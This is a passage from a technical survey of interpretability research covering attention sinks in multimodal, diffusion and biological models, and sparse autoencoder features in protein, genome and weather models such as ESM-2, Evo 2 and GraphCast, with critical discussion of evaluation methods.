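In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts pictures, come from both the vision network (the image encoder) and the language model itself. Three to five patches per picture leave the encoder with very long vectors, and the language model gives each about seven times as much attention as an ordinary patch. Other patches become sinks only inside the language model and have their extreme values in different channels. The encoder's sinks were enough to answer many questions about a whole scene but interfered with answering questions about details. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in work by Choi and colleagues.

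*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) instead reports that the language model largely disregards the encoder's sinks and forms its own. A comparison in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also points to the language model as the source of visual sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models. Visual sinks take 2% of the attention within the picture in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues didn't test LLaVA, so its sinks could still be inherited from the encoder.

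Seven of their ten models had substantial visual sinks. In four of the seven, every layer can attend to the text sink, and the visual sinks' keys (the vectors a head compares with its query) pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When the researchers gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received more than 90% of the attention within the picture. Removing this direction from the real visual sinks' keys shifted the attention they had been receiving back to the text sink and changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

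The other three models with substantial visual sinks are versions of Google's Gemma 4, and the keys of their visual sinks match the text sink's key less closely. Most layers in these models attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so a large image can push the text sink out of range. A few image patches then act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted, a third to a half of the attention from the question returned to the text.

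Massive activations are less consistent. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 models whose underlying language models all have massive activations on text. Only ten also had them on image tokens, though some of the other fifteen still had visual sinks. In nine of the ten, stopping the affected image token from attending to the text sink prevented its massive activation on at least 75% of images.

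### Diffusion, 3D and robotics models

Sinks also form in diffusion models, which generate a picture or text by gradually removing noise. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes high-norm tokens in the middle layers of several image generators. In some of these networks, removing the tokens changes how the pictures look but has little effect on their overall quality. In diffusion language models, the sinks move during generation, and removing them does only minor damage. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports such sinks in the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA. These models don't write from left to right, so no position has the special status of the first token in a causal model.

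The evidence from 3D and robotics is thinner. Su and colleagues cite LongStream, which reconstructs 3D scenes from long videos. Its developers identified dependence on the first frame as a sink problem and trained the network without that anchor. In robotics, RetoVLA takes register tokens from a vision encoder and feeds them to the part that plans movements, which improved real-world performance by 17.1%. This shows that registers contain useful information, but not that the planning part develops sinks.

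### Proteins and DNA

There seems to be no published measurement of attention sinks in a protein or DNA transformer, and Su and colleagues cover neither. The closest evidence for proteins is in *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024). It reports massive activations above 400 in some layers of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2, and none in a protein model of similar size built on Mamba, which has no attention. ESM-2 may well have attention sinks too, but Sun and colleagues showed that massive activations can occur with few sinks.

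An older protein model appears to have sinks. *Pre-training Protein Language Models with Label-Agnostic Binding Pairs Enhances Performance* (2020) describes early layers that attend mostly to the markers at the start and end of the chain, but this description is based on inspecting examples rather than measuring the pattern. The attention maps of the ESM-C heads that Pomerants and colleagues found to favour certain amino acids also have the vertical stripes typical of sinks, but these heads may be responding to content. For DNA, *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (2025) treats extreme values in models such as DNABERT-2 as an obstacle to running them efficiently, but this isn't evidence of sinks.

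### Architecture or data?

Attention sinks appear to result mainly from the architecture. Transformers develop them whether trained on text or photographs, which have little in common, and changing how attention works can remove or relocate the sinks. Architecture may also shape other features, since some features in weather models are locked to the model's grid.

But softmax attention doesn't guarantee a sink, because training also matters. Sun and colleagues removed most sinks by leaving predictions with little context out of training. This changed the training task but kept the same kind of data, so the effect of the data itself is still largely untested. The clearest test would be to train the same transformer in the same way on text and on proteins. If sinks formed in only one of the two models, the data would have to be part of the explanation.

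Sinks in networks without softmax would also count against the architectural account. A network without attention can't have attention sinks, but it can have high-norm tokens. Su and colleagues cite Mamba-R, which used registers to remove artifacts from an image network built on Mamba, an architecture without attention. Softmax can't have caused those artifacts, so the high-norm tokens in vision transformers may also have some other cause.

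## Do sparse autoencoders find real biology in protein and genome models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features in protein and genome models that match known biology. It is less certain whether the networks rely on those features, or whether the features are more useful than simpler methods. Biology is a good place to test SAEs because experts have labelled the binding sites, motifs and domains of many thousands of proteins, often down to individual amino acids, while no comparable catalogue exists for the contents of text.

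### Matching features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained an SAE on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. The model's running vector has 320 numbers, and each SAE has 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts review by hand.

Features are often much narrower than the database's labels. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision, the share of its active positions that lie inside the labelled region, is a perfect 1. Its recall, the share of labelled positions where it is active, is only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, so that one active position in a domain is enough, which raises the recall to 1. They then combined the two numbers:

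$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The feature scores 1 with their adjusted recall and 0.02 with ordinary recall. The adjustment is sensible for narrow features, but a high score doesn't mean a feature marks where a domain begins and ends.

A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 for some concept on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 "neurons", Simon and Zou's term for the individual numbers in the residual stream. Much of that gap comes from the SAE having 32 times as many units. At most 25% of a layer's features and 14% of its neurons passed. The range of concepts is better evidence, since the features matched 143 concepts and the neurons only 15, even though each layer has 320 neurons, enough to cover all 143. This fits superposition, but the comparison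 slightly favors the SAE, because nothing in a transformer's design encourages single numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful. The neurons inside the MLPs might have done better.

Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the resulting features responded to particular amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The matches in the real model must therefore come from what it learned in training.

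### One feature, from activation to test

Feature 939 in the fourth layer is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in one family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activates this feature but has no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The sequence around the active amino acid looked much like the labelled motifs, so they suspected that the label was missing. InterPro, a database that combines several others, does list a Nudix motif in that protein.

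The feature had led Simon and Zou to a real gap in Swiss-Prot, though another database had already filled it. But agreement with a database can't show whether ESM-2 uses the feature to predict amino acids. They tested whether features affect predictions using a simpler pattern, the glycine at every third position in collagen. Three features are active on such repeats. They gave ESM-2 the sequence MGPP_PP, where the blank comes three places after the glycine (G), and increased the activations of these three features only at the G. This made glycine more likely at the blank too. Features that respond to glycine in general changed only the prediction at the G. So the repeat features affect predictions as their labels imply, at least for this simple pattern.

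### Features for whole families

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, InterProt, for a larger version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Many of its features are specific to one protein family. One responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, but barely to similar helices in other proteins. The number of family-specific features rose when Adams and colleagues enlarged the dictionary or let fewer features be active at once, so it depends partly on the SAE.

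They also trained linear probes on the features to predict four properties, then checked which features had the largest weights. For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, the top features included one for a known signal that directs proteins there, made up of two clusters of positively charged amino acids separated by a gap of variable length. Predictions of heat stability depended mostly on how common certain amino acids are. A probe on ordinary activations could have made similar predictions, but its weights would have been much harder to interpret.

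### A dictionary for billions of proteins

The largest protein dictionary so far is for a 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C. It has 16,384 features, and exactly 64 are active on each amino acid. GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature, and the developers have published the activations for 6.8 billion proteins.

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these features to predict which kind of reaction an enzyme speeds up. They trained linear classifiers on 80% of a set of 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they also gave each test enzyme the class of its closest match in BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar proteins.

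| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Which three-letter stretches occur | 57.3% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% |
| SAE features, with strengths | 83.4% |
| Both kinds of SAE input | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no match for 123 of the 974 test proteins, and these count as errors. When it found a match, it was right about 92% of the time. The best SAE classifier got about 50 more proteins right overall than BLASTp, and that lead could come entirely from the 123 unmatched proteins. The classifier would still be useful in that case, since biologists most need help with proteins that have no recognisable relatives. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on ESM-C's ordinary activations, so the lead may come from ESM-C rather than the SAE.

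In a harder test, Hu and colleagues left out one enzyme class at a time and predicted which of seven broad groups its members belonged to. Predictions from the SAE features were correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for three-letter stretches and 14.3% for guessing. The paper also lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but the researchers found these through a keyword search of known domain names rather than the SAE.

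### Exons, viruses and protein shapes in Evo 2

Evo 2, the DNA model that mixes convolution with attention, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with an SAE analysis by the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire says the team chose layer 26 of 32, a convolutional layer, because its features looked the most interesting. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues looked for features that are more active in DNA with a given label than elsewhere, to match features with biology.

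In the human genome, separate features in Evo 2 mark coding regions, introns (stretches that cells cut out before making a protein), and the first and last bases of exons (the stretches that cells keep). These features also picked out exons and introns in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. Mammoths are closely related to elephants, so a species without such close relatives would have been a harder test. In the bacterium *E. coli*, other features mark DNA that encodes helices and flat sheets in proteins, even though Evo 2 was given no protein structures.

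Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human gene sequences in the model's input and found another feature, which activates after mutations that shift the reading frame and so garble the rest of the protein. The feature responds much less to milder mutations.

The best-tested feature is active on prophages, viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. It is also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in CRISPR arrays as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled those pieces, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates this position in the array with viruses rather than having memorised viral sequences. That is probably right, but it also means the feature can be active on DNA that isn't viral.

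*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature as a detector on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It worked well in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79. A single feature that scores this close to a trained classifier must capture a good deal about prophages, but geNomad is better for finding them.

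### Does a feature detect a site or just an amino acid?

A feature can look like a detector for a biological site when it only detects the amino acid that usually occurs there. For example, sugars often attach to proteins at asparagine. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, ten of them asparagine, and two of those ten carry a sugar. A feature that is equally active on all ten asparagines and less active elsewhere can't distinguish the two that carry a sugar, but it would still score 0.98 on AUROC, a common measure of detection. AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen site than on a randomly chosen non-site, with ties counting half. Here, the feature is less active on 190 of the 198 non-sites than on the sugar sites, and equally active on the other eight, so the score is (190 + 4)/198.

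Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, controlled for this in ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. ESMFold passes vectors from a large ESM-2 through a further 48 blocks, called the folding trunk. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already trained SAEs on the ESM-2 part, and Liu and colleagues trained theirs on the trunk. They compared each amino acid only with others of the same type in the same protein:

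$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(p,r)\in C} \text{AUROC}_{p,r},$$

where $C$ is the set of combinations of a protein $p$ and an amino-acid type $r$. The imaginary asparagine feature would score 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

They first chose the feature with the best ordinary AUROC for each kind of site, then chose again using the controlled score.

| Site | Amino-acid type alone | First choice, ordinary | First choice, controlled | Second choice, controlled |
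|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar attachment | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.782 |
| Active site | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Signal peptide | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

The feature that seemed to detect sugar attachment was almost entirely an asparagine detector. The dictionary also contained a feature that could distinguish some of the asparagines with sugars attached from those without, but the usual selection method did not select it. The control is therefore evidence against that selection method more than against the features. For signal peptides, short tags that direct a protein out of the cell, the selection method made no difference.

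This problem affects InterPLM's matches less because $F_1$ penalises false alarms more heavily. In the imaginary protein, the asparagine feature has a precision of 2/10 and a recall of 1, so its $F_1$ is 0.33, below the threshold for a match. The SAEs trained on shuffled weights also support this, since they had plenty of amino-acid features but no matches.

A second comparison in the ESMFold study is less favorable to the trunk's features. On 139 proteins linked to brain disease, they identified active sites with an AUROC of 0.899 where ESMFold's predicted structure had high confidence. An older method, which measures how little each position varies across related proteins, scored 0.927 and also did better on metal-binding and ligand-binding sites. InterPLM's published features scored 0.650 on active sites.

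The trunk's features are more informative about pairs of amino acids. Adding them to ESM-2's vectors raised the AUROC for detecting which amino acids touch from 0.636 to 0.954. For active sites, adding them raised it only from 0.978 to 0.984, so the trunk seems to get that information from ESM-2.

### Do the features follow the protein's shape?

Database labels can be too broad to describe what a feature does. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tested whether the shape of the backbone around an amino acid predicts where a feature is active in the smallest ESM-2 model. They described each stretch of 21 amino acids by measurements such as curvature, twist and contacts, along with a rough summary of its composition.

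Depending on the layer, 84% to 94% of the features were significantly related to shape, but with so much data even a weak relationship is statistically significant. For 82% to 95% of those features, the predictions scored below 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.01. In the layer with the best results, 6% scored above 0.6. Most features are therefore at least weakly related to local shape, but few are shape detectors.

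The method is more useful for telling apart features that share a label. Four features matched the same domain, which occurs in histidine kinases and the protein HSP90, but each was active in a different part of it. Setlur and colleagues also ablated increasing amounts of a feature related to contacts between distant amino acids, and ESM-2's predicted contacts changed steadily, which is evidence that the network uses the feature. Most of the shapes in the study are predictions from AlphaFold, which learned from many of the same protein families. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the argument partly circular, and they checked a small number of cases against experimental structures.

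### Steering and retraining

In Haque and colleagues' study, steering worked for glycine repeats but not reliably for antibodies. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports more success with enzymes, where fixing or removing selected features raised the predicted activity of the generated proteins. Their activity was not measured in a laboratory. Goodfire describes early signs of success in steering Evo 2 but says it is considerably harder than steering a language model.

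The features an SAE learns can also depend on the random starting point of its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same language model activations, changing only that starting point. In one case, using SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features were less consistent than those that penalize strong activations during training. InterProt, the ESM-C dictionary and the ESMFold study all use the less consistent kind, while InterPLM uses the other. Protein SAEs may be more or less stable than those for text, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to avoid this problem.

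An unstable dictionary can still contain accurate detectors. Feature 939 would find Nudix boxes even if a second SAE had no equivalent. But the absence of a feature for some motif is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that motif. Likewise, InterPLM's count of 2,548 matches depends as much on the particular SAE as on ESM-2.

### How the evidence compares with text

Simpler methods have also matched or beaten SAEs in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks and found that probes on SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. SAEs detected concepts less well than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept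 from the average on texts with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

The protein results are slightly more favourable. InterProt's probes did about as well as probes on ESM-2's activations on three tasks. They did better in most layers at predicting which parts of a protein form helices or strands. Steering could also matter more in biology, because users can't ask Evo 2 in words for a particular kind of gene.

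Biology's clearest advantage is in checking feature labels. For text, researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that features from language models with random weights did about as well on such tests as features from trained models, so a good score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. In InterPLM, Swiss-Prot's labels did distinguish the trained protein model from one with shuffled weights, which produced no matches.

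### The pull towards known biology

Comparing features with curated labels can only confirm biology that curators have already recorded. Fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across the layers match Swiss-Prot concepts, and the rest could be undiscovered biology, quirks of the training data or noise. Short motifs are especially poorly covered. The main database of these motifs in plants, animals and other complex organisms held only about 350 in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

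The labels also influence which features researchers see. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot, so they could have discarded an SAE with better features for unknown motifs. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues go further and use known concepts to guide the SAE's training, because ordinary features often mix several meanings. This may produce cleaner features, but it is likely to increase the bias towards what biologists already know.

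Asking a language model to describe the unlabelled features only partly avoids this. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The typical correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. But Claude also received the database's information about each protein, so its descriptions drew on existing knowledge too.

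Some features can be checked without labels. A disulfide bond joins two cysteines, so if a feature correctly marks a bonded cysteine, another should be close by. Liu and colleagues applied their disulfide detector to human proteins with no recorded functional sites. Of the 1,121 cysteines it flagged, 594 had a possible partner within 6.5 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) in the predicted shape. The flagged cysteines are useful candidates, but many are probably false alarms.

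Features with no known meaning are harder to check. One of InterProt's best predictors of whether a protein ends up in a membrane is active mainly on long runs of alanine, and nobody knows why. Adams and colleagues suggest it could reflect biased training data, a weakness of the SAE or of ESM-2, or a mechanism that biologists haven't discovered. A laboratory could start to test these explanations by altering the alanine runs in a few of these proteins and checking whether they still reach the membrane.

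## Do sparse autoencoders find real physics in weather models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features in weather models that follow storms, seasons and the time of day, and changing some of these features changes the forecast in a physically plausible way. It is less clear whether a feature does what its label suggests. Weather models are good for testing this because researchers can check the changed forecast against known physical laws. Most of the work so far is on GraphCast, a graph network rather than a transformer.

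### How GraphCast passes messages

GraphCast takes in the weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. To forecast further, it runs again on its own prediction. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that a ten-day forecast takes less than a minute.

An encoder first moves the readings from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh around the globe. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, describe this mesh as a combination of increasingly fine meshes. The coarsest is an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Six rounds of splitting every triangle into four give 40,962 points. GraphCast keeps the links from every round, so the 12 original points have both short links and links thousands of kilometres long, while the 30,720 points added in the last round have only short ones.

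Each point has a running vector of 512 numbers, and each link has a vector too. In each of 16 layers, the vector at point $i$ changes to

$$v_i' = v_i + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{node}}\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \to i} \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{edge}}(e_{ji}, v_j, v_i)\Big).$$

The inner MLP computes a message from each linked point $j$, using the vectors at both ends and the link's own vector $e_{ji}$. The outer MLP combines the sum of these messages with point $i$'s current vector. As in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector. Unlike in a transformer, the mesh fixes which points can exchange information, and the messages are summed without weights that must add up to one. After the last layer, a decoder turns the vectors back into weather maps.

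### Features for days, seasons and storms

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on the vector at each point in layer 8, halfway through GraphCast. They collected these vectors by running GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point.

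Many of the features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over deserts in the early morning, and another over the rainforests of the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia during the day. Two more follow the spread of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the weather, but they show only a correlation. Cold polar air also spreads and retreats with the seasons, so the features could be following the air instead. A better test would check whether the features still match the ice after accounting for temperature and time of year.

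MacMillan and Ouellette then trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so a cycle in a feature may come straight from the input. The two networks differed more in their most active features, which resembled weather patterns in the trained network but mostly marked fixed regions of the globe in the random one. The researchers compared 20 features from each network by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the equivalent test on proteins, which counted matches with a database.

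For cyclones, they compared features with maps on which people had marked storms, using $F_1$, the measure of precision and recall from the protein studies. The best cyclone feature scored 0.48, and the best neuron (here, one of the 512 numbers in the vector) scored 0.01. The feature is clearly the better detector, but the gap is so large partly because only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone. A neuron that was active at every storm point and at just 1% of the others would score about 0.02, so a score of 0.01 doesn't mean the neuron contains no information about storms.

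The SAEs' advantage over neurons was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. A single neuron scored 0.30, better than one of the SAEs. None of the SAEs had a good feature for blocking, which happens when a high-pressure system stalls and holds up the weather around it. The best score for blocking was 0.1.

### One storm, many features

SAEs trained from different random starting points can give different cyclone features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five such SAEs on layer 8 of the weather model and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Every SAE had a feature that followed cyclones, but the best feature's median $F_1$ ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five. SAEs for language models vary in a similar way. Even the highest-scoring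 feature matched some stages of a storm much better than others. It scored 0.85 on Hurricane Dorian near its peak, but was weak while the storm was forming and as it faded.

Liu and colleagues also measured how widely the information about a storm is spread across a dictionary. They scored every feature on how well it matched one property of the storms, such as position, and calculated

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

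where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score. If four features share the score equally, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4, and if one feature has all of it, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. The result was about 19 for a storm's position, 60 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. The last figure may be inflated, because the measure rewards any feature whose strength is usually in the right range, even if it doesn't rise and fall with the storm. Still, the "cyclone feature" is only the best match in one dictionary, and other features carry some of the same information.

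Liu and colleagues then followed these features through all 16 layers. For each layer, they took the feature that best matched the storm's current position and compared it with the storm's position six hours later. The features matched the current position at least as well as the future one up to layer 7, and matched the future position better from layer 8 onwards. This would be expected if the layers gradually turn the present weather into the forecast, although the researchers didn't test whether GraphCast uses these features.

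### Making a hurricane stronger or weaker

MacMillan and Ouellette did test this for their cyclone feature, in forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's strength by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They also added back the part of each vector that the SAE couldn't rebuild, so that the SAE's errors wouldn't affect the forecast.

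Strengthening the feature gave Ida faster winds and a lower central pressure, and weakening it did the opposite. The largest factor produced a physically impossible runaway storm. With the other factors, Ida kept roughly its normal path and died down after reaching land.

Wind and pressure also changed together, as physics requires. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward force on the circling air and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

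$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed, $g$ gravity and $f$ the strength of the rotation effect. Close to the eye, the $v^2/r$ term is much larger than the rotation term, so a 10% faster wind requires a pressure slope about 20% steeper. The forecasts kept this balance for moderate changes to the feature, and also largely conserved mass.

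These results are good evidence that the feature affects how strong a storm GraphCast predicts, but weaker evidence that the feature itself encodes the balance between wind and pressure. Eight more layers process the vectors after the edit, and they may correct an unrealistic storm because they were trained on realistic ones. MacMillan and Ouellette do not determine how much of the result comes from this correction.

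### Can a physical label be trusted?

GraphCast tends to underestimate cyclones that intensify quickly. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tried to correct this with two other features from the same SAE, one linked to rising air, a sign of convection, and the other to rotating air near the surface. They labelled each feature by what was unusual about the weather where it was active.

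For each storm, they changed the feature's strength $f$ within 1,500 km of the centre to

$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\, 0),$$

where $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. If the strength is 5 and the normal level is 2, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raises it to 8, and setting $\alpha$ to 0 lowers it to 2.

Across seven cyclones, setting $\alpha$ to 0 reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature, compared with less than 0.1 hPa for a set of control features. This is a weak comparison because the controls had almost no activity to remove inside the storm. They are active about as often as the convection features worldwide, but inside the storm they were only about 2% as strong.

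Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last picked the best $\alpha$ for each storm after seeing the results, which a forecaster couldn't do. They therefore also chose $\alpha$ for each storm using only the other six storms, and compared the results with ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error on those six to the predicted pressure.

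| Error in central pressure (hPa) | Unmodified | Convection, best α in hindsight | Convection, α from other storms | Rotation, α from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
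| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

When the strength was chosen without hindsight, amplifying the convection feature gave a larger median error than leaving the forecast alone. For Typhoon Haishen, the strength that suited the other storms more than doubled the error. Amplifying the rotation feature reduced the error in every storm. Bias correction had a slightly lower median error than the rotation feature. It also doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it changes only the reported pressure, while amplifying a feature changes the whole storm.

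Even the result for the rotation feature needs some caution. All seven storms intensified rapidly, and GraphCast usually forecasts such storms as too weak, so almost anything that steadily deepened them would help. In another test, on five Southern Hemisphere storms, doubling a group of three convection features lowered the error in four and raised it in one. ERA5, which supplied the "correct" pressures, is also a poor guide to how strong these storms really were. Its lowest pressures for the main seven are more than 40 hPa too high.

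The interventions show that both features influence storm strength, but they don't show that the convection feature does so through convection. Rising air, rotation and low pressure occur together in a cyclone, so a feature that represented only the storm's overall strength could be mistaken for any of them. The convection label would be better supported if amplifying the feature in a forecast first strengthened the rising air and rain, and the pressure fell afterwards.

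### Features tied to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features, which MacMillan and Ouellette called grid-locked, track positions on its mesh instead of the weather. Gu and Last identified six by shifting all the input weather east or west and checking whether each feature moved with it or stayed at the same mesh points.

They measured each feature's importance by its effect on the predicted height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather. Ablating one grid-locked feature raised the two-day forecast error by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Ablating a feature that covers a similar area but marks land had almost no effect. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less, especially those active at fewer points. Still, the one large effect shows that a feature can be important to a forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere.

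Nobody yet knows what this feature does. Points on the mesh differ in the number and length of their links, so GraphCast may benefit from a signal that distinguishes them. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might help carry local information around the globe. In a first test of this idea, ablating one such feature barely changed the effects of amplifying the rotation feature.

The feature may also act as a constant that later layers have learned to depend on. Setting it to zero would then disrupt those layers even if it contained no information about that day's weather. Some attention sinks in vision transformers behave like this. Researchers could test for this in GraphCast by setting the feature to its average strength instead of zero.

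### Do the findings hold for transformers?

Microsoft's Aurora is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast. It cuts weather maps into patches and applies attention within local windows. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues trained SAEs on all 48 layers of a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution (*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, 2026). Some features follow day and night, and others cover particular regions or most of the globe.

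One strong feature in Aurora is active almost entirely along a single line of latitude, and Hu and colleagues consider this feature an artifact of the model. It may be Aurora's equivalent of a grid-locked feature, but Gu and Last's test couldn't show whether it is, because shifting the weather east or west doesn't move a band of latitude.

Ablating the feature that accounted for the largest share of any patch's activation changed predicted surface ozone by 0.84 parts per billion on average, and by as much as 24 in some places. It also changed predictions for other pollutants, in patterns that don't match any single chemical process. Aurora itself may be part of the problem, since it sometimes predicts negative concentrations. If the model hasn't learned the chemistry properly, even a perfect SAE wouldn't find clean chemical features in it.

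The best evidence for a cyclone feature in a transformer comes from a much smaller model, SONNY. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, compared an ordinary SAE with one that learns a flexible curve for each feature's strength. Both found a feature within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. Only the flexible SAE found one for the European heatwave of 2019; the ordinary SAE's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Adding the heatwave feature's direction to the activations warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.4 °C on average and by more than 3 °C in places, with little change elsewhere.

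Cheon concludes that SAEs for weather models need this flexibility. That may be right, but 44.5% of the ordinary SAE's features were dead (hardly ever active), compared with 4.8% of the flexible one's. With a better training method, the ordinary SAE might have found the heatwave too.

Studies of Aurora that use other methods are harder to compare with the GraphCast results. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, looked for the directions in which a small Aurora's activations vary most. The direction with the most variation separated winter from summer, but stormy and calm days overlapped. The overlap doesn't rule out a storm feature, because storms are rare and contribute little to overall variation, and the study had only 17 stormy days.

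Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained a probe that told land from sea with 99.9% accuracy. But Aurora receives a map of land and sea as input, so the probe may only be recovering that input. Another probe detected 95% of places in the hottest quarter of conditions for Europe, but 80% of those in the hottest 1%. All the data came from less than three days of weather.

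The closest comparison between architectures uses a version of the tuned lens rather than SAEs. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) translated the vectors at each layer and passed them through the model's own decoder to produce weather maps. They did this for GraphCast and two transformers, Aurora and ArchesWeather.

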